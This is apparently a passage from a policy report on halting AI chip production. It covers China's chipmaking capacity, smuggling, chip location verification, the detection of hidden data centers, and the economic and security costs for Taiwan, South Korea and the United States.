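If TSMC had stopped in 2026 and China had not, China could have kept up 2 to 4 percent of world output. Samsung and Intel could have added a little more. China's output would barely change how fast the world's computing power grows, but it would matter a great deal to China. Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, so a year's production would roughly double their stock. That production also exceeds the 760,000 H100-equivalents in the largest data center of May 2026. A Chinese lab that got most of these chips could train a frontier model.

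China's share could rise if a halt covered only processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would lose most of their HBM customers, while Chinese designers would need HBM more than anything else. The three companies could switch to ordinary memory, but some HBM might reach China unless governments also stopped its production or enforced the export ban more strictly. Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, raising its output from about 1 million to 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

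A long halt would give Chinese factories time to expand. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about a fifth of all the AI computing power that would exist after a halt at the start of 2027. China would then have the only growing supply of AI chips, and other countries would have a strong reason to end the halt.

Chips that China buys before a halt could matter more than those it makes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

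### China's own lithography machines

China's chipmakers want to raise advanced production to more than 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. They depend on imported lithography machines, and China's replacements are at an early stage. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company has delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type, for 28-nanometer production. China makes five lithography machines a year and ASML makes 130 (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026).

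China also has a prototype EUV machine, completed in early 2025, according to a Reuters report summarized by Asia Times. The machine produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The government wants it to make one by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

China still has far to go on the EUV light source alone. In the autumn of 2026, the startup Langdao Silex exhibited a 15-watt source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. An early generation of ASML's production machines delivered 125 to 150 watts, and even that was too little for high-volume manufacturing. The actual gap is probably larger, because Langdao seems to measure the light where it originates, while ASML measures it after the first mirror has collected it.

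Analysts quoted by 聯合新聞網 think China will need at least ten years to match current EUV technology. A halt lasting two or three years would probably end before China had EUV machines in volume production, but a halt of ten years might not.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling only moves existing chips, so it does not add to the world's computing power. But it can get chips to a lab that is not supposed to have them, or hide them from inspectors. A production halt would make used accelerators more valuable, so smugglers would earn more from each one.

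Estimates of chip smuggling are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Nvidia calls the known cases "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A single lab could build a large cluster with 140,000 chips, but smugglers usually sell to many buyers.

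Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled HBM from the monthly revenue of two distributors suspected of sending it to China. It subtracted what they would normally earn and divided the rest by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. An extra $100 million, for example, would mean 6.7 million gigabytes, enough for about 69,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative. Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, so a distributor's revenue could rise without any smuggling.

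Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries, where Chinese companies had rented computing power to train models. It also began to limit Chinese companies' remote access to large clusters.

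### What location checks would change

A chip can help prove where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The server sends a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, which sets an upper limit on the distance:

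greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × response time ÷ 2

If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Several servers together can therefore show which country or region a chip is in. The weakness is that a smuggler could extract the chip's key, put it into another computer at the approved location, and send the chip elsewhere.

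The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to be trackable. According to Infobae, the bill allows inspections, sworn statements by companies or location signals from the chips. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached a forbidden user.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

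Nvidia has since started to do something similar. On November 30, 2026, it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports what chips they have and where those chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs, less than 2 percent of the number Nvidia will make in 2026.

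The bill is close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding it to the annual defense bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Both chambers still have to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

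The law would only partly help a later halt. It covers exports, so it would not track chips that stay in the United States. It would also have to take effect well before the halt, because few new chips would leave the factories afterwards. Location checks would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Malaysia, since the chip would be where it was supposed to be. The government also could not switch off a missing chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to confirm they have a valid license before going online.

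### Finding chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems. Governments must stop monitored data centers from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored data centers, and find existing chips that their owners have hidden. If production stopped or every new chip was tracked, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

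Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data on chip owners to estimate how many chips could be hidden. The data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a specific company. (The total matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the number of physical chips is probably lower.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

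Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold only about 15 percent of the chips, though its search was limited to large sites and public sources.

Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, yet it can fit into a building of 2,000 square meters. Buildings that small rarely have cooling towers, so one that does stands out. In a test, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

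The table shows how a site's appearance changes with its size, and how long training a model there would take. The training times are for chips running at 40 percent of their peak eight-bit speed. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the limit in the MIRI draft agreement is 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100s | Power | Cooling | Time to train Grok 4 | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | 10 weeks | 3.5 hours |
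| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 2 years | 1.5 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like that of a hotel or hospital | 20 years | 2 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 200 years | 5 months |

Small data centers are hard to identify from electricity records too. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and so do millions of other businesses. An owner can also avoid the records by generating power on site.

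Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that as the computing power needed for dangerous training falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before production tracking does. Inspectors would have to find a few conspicuous sites if training took 100,000 chips, but only a shipping container if it took 100. Tracking production also gets harder, but more slowly, because a factory has to account for every chip no matter how few are needed for dangerous training, and a secret fab would be larger than the data centers it supplied.

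This conclusion is firmer than the 10-megawatt figure, which comes from a single study of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government that tried to hide a data center might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a site just below 10 megawatts can hold more computing power every year. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what they would do about a violation.

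### Could someone build a secret fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today. Its owner would need EUV machines that only ASML makes and services, and tens of billions of dollars' worth of other equipment.

China's EUV project shows that a state can keep part of such an effort secret for a time. The builders used parts of older ASML machines from the secondhand market, according to StratNews Global, and thousands of engineers took part. People familiar with the project told Reuters about it before the machine had made a chip. A fab would need many such machines and a steady supply of wafers, chemicals and spare parts.

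A small fab with DUV machines is more plausible. Suppose it processed 1,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 chips like Nvidia's A100, and half of the chips worked. It would make 360,000 working chips a year, equal to about 115,000 H100s. But it would also need 1.8 million stacks of HBM a year and a plant to package the chips, so its owner would have to hide memory and packaging factories too, or divert output from existing ones. A government could more easily make AI chips in a fab that officially made something else, but inspectors inside the fab would have a good chance of noticing.

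### Gaming cards and scattered sites

People who cannot get AI accelerators could try consumer graphics cards, which use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. If a halt covered only AI chips that use HBM, these cards would stay on sale.

Gaming cards are a poor substitute for AI chips in large clusters. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has about a fifth of the H100's speed in 16-bit calculations and 32 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Matching the speed of 100,000 H100s would take about 470,000 cards. At full load, the cards would draw 270 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H100s, so the cluster would be easier to find. The cards also lack the H100's fast direct links to neighboring chips, so it is harder to split a large model among them. They are more useful for running or fine-tuning small models.

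Spreading training over many sites is a more serious way around a halt. Scher and Thiergart expect that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 H100s, and each site would draw only about five megawatts, too little for satellites to find it reliably.

Slow connections between sites make it difficult to train one model across them. Normally, all the chips combine their results after each training step, which might take ten seconds. If they had to exchange one terabyte over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, each exchange would take 13 minutes, and training would be about 80 times slower. But each site can train its own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps before the sites merge their copies. The delay would then be tolerable, with 13 minutes of data exchange after every 83 minutes of training. The copies diverge between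 merges, so the model learns somewhat less from the same amount of computing.

This would not work nearly as well with gaming cards in people's homes. Uploading one terabyte at 20 megabits a second takes more than four and a half days.

Because scattered sites can work together, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centers. They also suggest limiting the connections of known clusters. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside connection only fast enough to send text to users, which is too slow for ordinary training. The limit would have to be very strict because developers need less bandwidth if they merge their copies of a model less often.

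### Do small leaks matter?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI, so a smuggler with a few hundred cannot compete with the leading labs. Even 10,000 hidden H100s would take about two years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, and by then the resulting model would be far behind the frontier. Under a halt meant only to slow the frontier, governments could tolerate many small leaks, but China's chip production is too large to count as one.

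Small leaks matter much more if an agreement bans any model above a fixed level of capability. The same 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half. Better algorithms add to the danger because, at the rates of progress Barnett collected, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take only 10²⁴ FLOP after about one and a half to six years. A hundred chips in a shipping container could then train it in five months.

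## Economic costs and the security of Taiwan

The cost of a halt depends mainly on how precisely it targets AI chips. Ending the production of AI accelerators alone would hurt their makers and investors, and above all Taiwan and South Korea. Ending all production at TSMC would also cut off the supply of chips for phones, computers and cars, and would probably cause a global recession. Either halt would change how much other countries depend on Taiwan, and many people there regard that dependence as part of the island's defense against China.

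### What stopping only AI chips would cost

AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of TSMC's $122 billion revenue in 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). If that means 18 percent, they earned the company about $22 billion. TSMC has not given a share for 2026, but its results and forecasts allow a rough range:

- **Low estimate: $35 billion.** TSMC expected accelerator revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year until 2029. One year of such growth gives about $35 billion, or 20 percent of the $176 billion that TSMC is likely to earn in 2026.
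- **High estimate: $68 billion.** High-performance computing will bring in about $46 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. If all of that increase came from accelerators, they would earn $68 billion, or 39 percent.

High-performance computing also includes ordinary processors and networking chips, and TSMC would lose some of those sales too, since every AI server needs them.

The lost accelerator revenue would equal 3 to 7 percent of Taiwan's roughly $1 trillion GDP. ABC Color's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PIB del 13,28 % en 2026* (2026) reports that Taiwan's government expects the economy to grow by 13.28 percent in 2026, largely because of AI. A halt could therefore cancel a quarter to half of that exceptional growth through TSMC's lost revenue alone.

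Taiwan also assembles most of the world's AI servers. Electronic components and information and communication products made up 76.6 percent of its exports in January and February 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's February exports rise for 28th straight month, hit new high* (2026). Information and communication products, which include servers, were the larger of the two groups. Much of a server's price covers imported parts, so Taiwan's income would fall by less than its exports.

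The chip share of South Korea's exports seems to overstate their dependence on AI. Semiconductors accounted for 51.8 percent of exports in November 2026 and three-quarters of the increase over the previous November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. These figures include every kind of memory, not just the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips. The world spent about $35 billion on HBM in 2025, and South Korean companies supplied about four-fifths of it, which would be about $28 billion, or 4 percent of the country's exports that year.

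Lower prices for ordinary memory could cost South Korea more than the lost HBM sales. Data centers buy large amounts of ordinary memory, so a halt would reduce demand for it while Samsung and SK Hynix were moving their HBM lines over to making it. Park Sang-hyun, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026), names a sharp slowdown in AI investment as one of the few things that could seriously shake chip exports.

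A halt would affect the United States mainly through investment and share prices. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software, about 4 percent of US GDP, accounted for 92 percent of economic growth in the first half of 2025. That share probably overstates the cost of a halt, because the category includes much besides AI and because the United States imports most of its AI hardware. If companies stopped buying it, imports would fall along with investment, which would reduce the effect on GDP.

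The largest American technology companies make up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, and TSMC's ten biggest customers are together worth $14 trillion, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). If those ten lost a fifth of their value, shareholders would lose $2.8 trillion. Economists often assume that households cut annual spending by about three cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. Even if Americans owned all the shares, their spending would fall by about $84 billion, or 0.3 percent of US GDP. A market crash that also made banks unwilling to lend could do much more damage.

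### What losing Taiwan's chips would cost

Most estimates of a complete loss assume a war or a blockade. Bloomberg Economics modeled the first year of each, and 聯合新聞網's *牽一髮動全身！「台灣問題」衝擊全球經濟 若開戰歐盟恐損2兆美元* reports a later Bloomberg estimate for a war. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* describes a confidential 2022 study that comes closer to a simple production stop. The consulting firm McKinsey wrote the study for the Semiconductor Industry Association and examined what would happen if companies could get no chips from Taiwan.

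| Estimate | Scenario | World GDP | Taiwan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | War between the US and China | −9.6% | −40% | −6.6% | −11% |
| Bloomberg, June 2026 | War between the US and China | More than −8% | −40% | −7.3% | −8.6% |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | One-year blockade of Taiwan | −5.3% | −12.5% | −3.2% | −8.9% |
| McKinsey, 2022 | No chips from Taiwan | Not given | Not given | −11% | −16% |

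The blockade scenario is a better guide to the cost of a halt at TSMC than the war scenario, because the war estimates include closed ports, a complete end to trade between the United States and China, and a 40 percent loss for Taiwan that Bloomberg took from other modern wars. McKinsey estimates larger losses than Bloomberg, even though McKinsey's scenario contains no fighting. McKinsey's study is not public, so outsiders can't check its assumptions.

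Bloomberg bases its estimate of a blockade's cost on Taiwan's share of chip capacity, which it puts at 62 percent for the most advanced processors and 31 percent for less advanced chips. It assumes that a factory missing one essential chip can't finish its product. Output of smartphones and other advanced electronics would therefore fall by 60 percent, and output of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. Industries that use chips directly produce about 5.3 percent of the world's economic output, so the direct loss would be between 1.6 and 3.2 percent of world GDP. Losses at those industries' suppliers, new tariffs and falling share prices make up the rest of the estimated loss.

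A peaceful stop at TSMC would bring no tariffs, and other Taiwanese companies could still make older chips for cars. The stop could also last longer than the year Bloomberg assumes. If Taiwan's share of advanced processors is nearer the usual figure of 90 percent, losses in phones and computers would be larger than the model shows. Bloomberg estimates that Apple could lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales, while the personal computer market would shrink by only 30 to 40 percent because Intel makes many of its own processors.

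The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that chip-using industries could lose up to $1.6 trillion in annual revenue in a blockade, according to The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. This figure can't be compared directly with the GDP figures in the table, because revenue counts the same part again each time a company sells it on.

Companies would have few alternatives if their chip supply stopped. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) contrasts chips with oil, which countries can store and buy elsewhere. A manufacturer that changes its chip supplier may have to rewrite software and recertify the product. Bloomberg expects stocks of chips to run out within weeks of a blockade, while McKinsey thought many of the biggest American technology companies could keep operating for several months. A planned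 halt would give companies more time than a blockade if TSMC could finish and ship the wafers already in its fabs.

### What past interruptions show

The car chip shortage of 2021 began in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed showrooms and carmakers canceled chip orders. Foundries sold the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics, so carmakers had to wait for chips when car sales recovered. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that they built 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 and lost $210 billion in sales, often because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. A single missing part could hold up a whole car even though the world's chip sales rose by about a quarter that year. The shortage is therefore good evidence for what a complete stop at TSMC would do, but much weaker evidence for the effects of a halt limited to AI chips, which would free capacity for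 other customers.

A magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, forced TSMC to evacuate some of its fabs. More than 70 percent of its equipment was working again within ten hours, and all of it within three days. TSMC put its losses at about NT$3 billion, or less than $100 million, and made up most of the lost output in the same quarter. This disruption resembles only the first days of a halt. Customers barely noticed it because they had chips in stock and TSMC was working to catch up.

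The Nexperia dispute of 2025 is the closest of the three to a deliberate halt, because governments caused it. On September 30, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China responded on October 4 by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the company's chips. Honda stopped production at a Mexican factory later that month. China then began allowing some exports again, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19.

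The Nexperia shortage came from China's retaliation against the Dutch order, which did not require the company to stop making anything. Any halt imposed without China's agreement would also risk retaliation. China could, for example, withhold rare earth metals, as it did in 2025. But a shortage of AI accelerators would affect far fewer industries, because accelerators are used almost only in AI servers, while Nexperia's chips go into millions of cars.

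### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects the island from attack. China would damage its own industry by attacking, and the United States and its allies have an economic reason to help defend Taiwan.

In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that American export controls have weakened the protection Taiwan's chip industry gives it against a Chinese attack. China has less to lose from an attack now that it cannot freely buy the most advanced chips made in Taiwan. But it still has something to lose, because Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo buy processors that TSMC makes for Qualcomm and MediaTek.

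If TSMC stopped making only AI chips, Taiwan would keep some of the protection it gets from other countries' dependence on its chips. American companies would still need TSMC's chips for phones and computers, but Taiwan would no longer supply the chips the US government most depends on in its competition with China. If TSMC stopped making chips altogether, customers would look for other suppliers over the years, and Taiwan would lose influence with each customer that found one.

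Other deterrents do not depend on chips, such as the risk to China's trade through the Taiwan Strait. This trade was worth nearly $1.3 trillion in 2024 and included a third of China's imports, according to a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies described in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked*.

As chip production moves to Arizona, the United States has less to lose if Taiwan falls, but China also gains less by cutting off Taiwan's fabs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see the greatest danger in the years before the move is complete. They expect the United States to depend on Taiwan until at least 2030, so Chinese leaders who wanted to slow American AI might see a reason to act before then.

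Taiwan's government accepts that TSMC will build plants abroad but wants the center of the industry to stay at home. Mickle reports that it has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology in Taiwan first. In February 2026, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said she had told American officials that moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip capacity to the United States was impossible. In her view, the network of suppliers built up over decades could not be relocated.

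### Does American AI make TSMC a target?

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks an American lead in AI could give China a reason to destroy TSMC. His argument has three steps:

1. Advanced AI might give the United States a military advantage that China could not overcome.
2. That AI depends on fabs in Taiwan, which Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion.
3. If only the United States were about to have such AI, China's best strategy would be "taking TSMC off of the board".

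He concludes that China should depend on TSMC too. He would let Nvidia sell chips to China and let Huawei and other Chinese companies order from TSMC, but ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. Amodei compares selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The two disagree partly about whether a stronger Chinese AI industry is more dangerous than a China with nothing to lose from an attack on TSMC.

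Powers-Riggs and Bresnick take the danger seriously but give reasons why China might hold back. Its leaders see Taiwan mainly as a political question, and they may doubt that AI will soon be powerful enough to decide a war. China's economy is fragile, and its military has little combat experience. The first step in Thompson's argument is about what China's leaders believe, so American claims of a coming decisive lead could increase the risk even if those claims were wrong.

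A strike on TSMC would also leave intact the American chips already installed in data centers, which far outnumber China's. It would slow the growth of the American lead but not remove it. China would therefore have to strike years before American AI became decisive, when Chinese leaders would be least sure that it ever would. By Bloomberg's estimates, the attack could cost China around a tenth of its GDP if it led to war.

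A production halt that the United States and China both observed would weaken the reason for a strike, since TSMC would no longer be adding to the American lead. A development pause by American labs alone would weaken it less, because TSMC would still be sending them chips and China could not be sure that they would stay paused.

### Who would bear the cost

| Who is affected | Labs stop training | Foundries stop making AI chips | TSMC stops completely |
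|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Owners and lenders of the labs, then cloud companies | Owners of chip designers, TSMC and memory makers | Owners of almost any company that uses chips |
| Workers | Mainly AI researchers and builders of data centers | Chip and server workers, mostly in Asia | Also workers in phone, computer and car factories |
| Users | Keep existing models but get no better ones | Pay more for AI as computing power becomes scarce | Also face shortages of phones, computers and cars |
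| Countries | Mainly the United States | Taiwan and South Korea most of all | The whole world, Taiwan most of all |

When labs stop, much of the loss falls on people who chose to invest in AI. A halt in chip production puts more of it on people who did not make that choice, including TSMC's suppliers and server factory workers. A halt could also benefit some large technology companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own many of the installed chips, which would become more valuable if nobody could buy new ones. Nvidia has no such protection, because most of its income comes from selling new chips.

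Public budgets would also lose a large sum. TSMC earned about NT$1.47 trillion in the second and third quarters of 2026 and expected to pay 17 to 18 percent of its profits in tax. That is roughly NT$310 billion, or almost $10 billion, for half a year, and most of it presumably goes to Taiwan. AI chips account for only part of this tax, but losing that part would leave Taiwan's government with less money for supporting workers and for defense.

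### Compensation

Governments sometimes compensate companies for forced shutdowns. In 2021, Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion for closing their nuclear plants early, which is roughly what TSMC earns from AI accelerators in two to four weeks.

Compensating TSMC for a year without making accelerators could cost close to the $35 billion to $68 billion in revenue it would have earned from them. Its lost profit would be smaller, but most of a foundry's costs continue when its machines are idle. TSMC could recover some of the money by making other chips. A permanent buyout of the kind Krueger proposes would cost far more, since The Standard's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast* (2026) puts the company's market value at $2.1 trillion.

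Who received the money would also matter. Foreign investors own about 70% of TSMC's shares, so a payment to shareholders would mostly leave Taiwan, where many of the people who lost work would live. A fund for Taiwan would have to cover employees, suppliers, server makers and lost tax revenue as well. South Korea would have a similar claim.

No government has offered to cover the costs of a halt. If a halt made the world safer, every country would benefit whether or not it contributed, so each would have a reason to let others pay. The United States could also try to impose a halt through export controls without paying. It did not compensate TSMC for losing Huawei as a customer in 2020. Other customers made up for that loss, but they could not do so after a general halt.

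### Why a request to TSMC is a request to Taiwan

Taiwan's government holds too few shares to direct TSMC, but the United States already negotiates with both together. When Taiwanese officials came to Washington in 2025 to ask for lower tariffs, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that they encourage TSMC to invest more in the United States or run Intel's factories. The officials objected that TSMC was private, Mickle reports, but after Lutnick insisted, they met its executives and asked for help. TSMC was willing to invest more but did not want to work with Intel.

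Taiwan's government can pass a request on to TSMC but cannot guarantee that the company will agree. A request to stop making AI chips would be much harder to pass on than a request to build more plants, because the government would be asking the country's largest company to give up its fastest-growing business. It would also be asking voters to accept slower growth and perhaps less American interest in defending Taiwan.

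Money could make up for Taiwan's economic losses but not for its loss of security. Taiwan might therefore want security commitments in return, such as weapons or a clearer American promise to defend it. China would oppose such commitments, but a lasting halt would probably need China's cooperation too. An agreement between Washington and Beijing without Taiwan would avoid that dispute, but they would be deciding the future of an industry that Taiwan considers essential to its survival.
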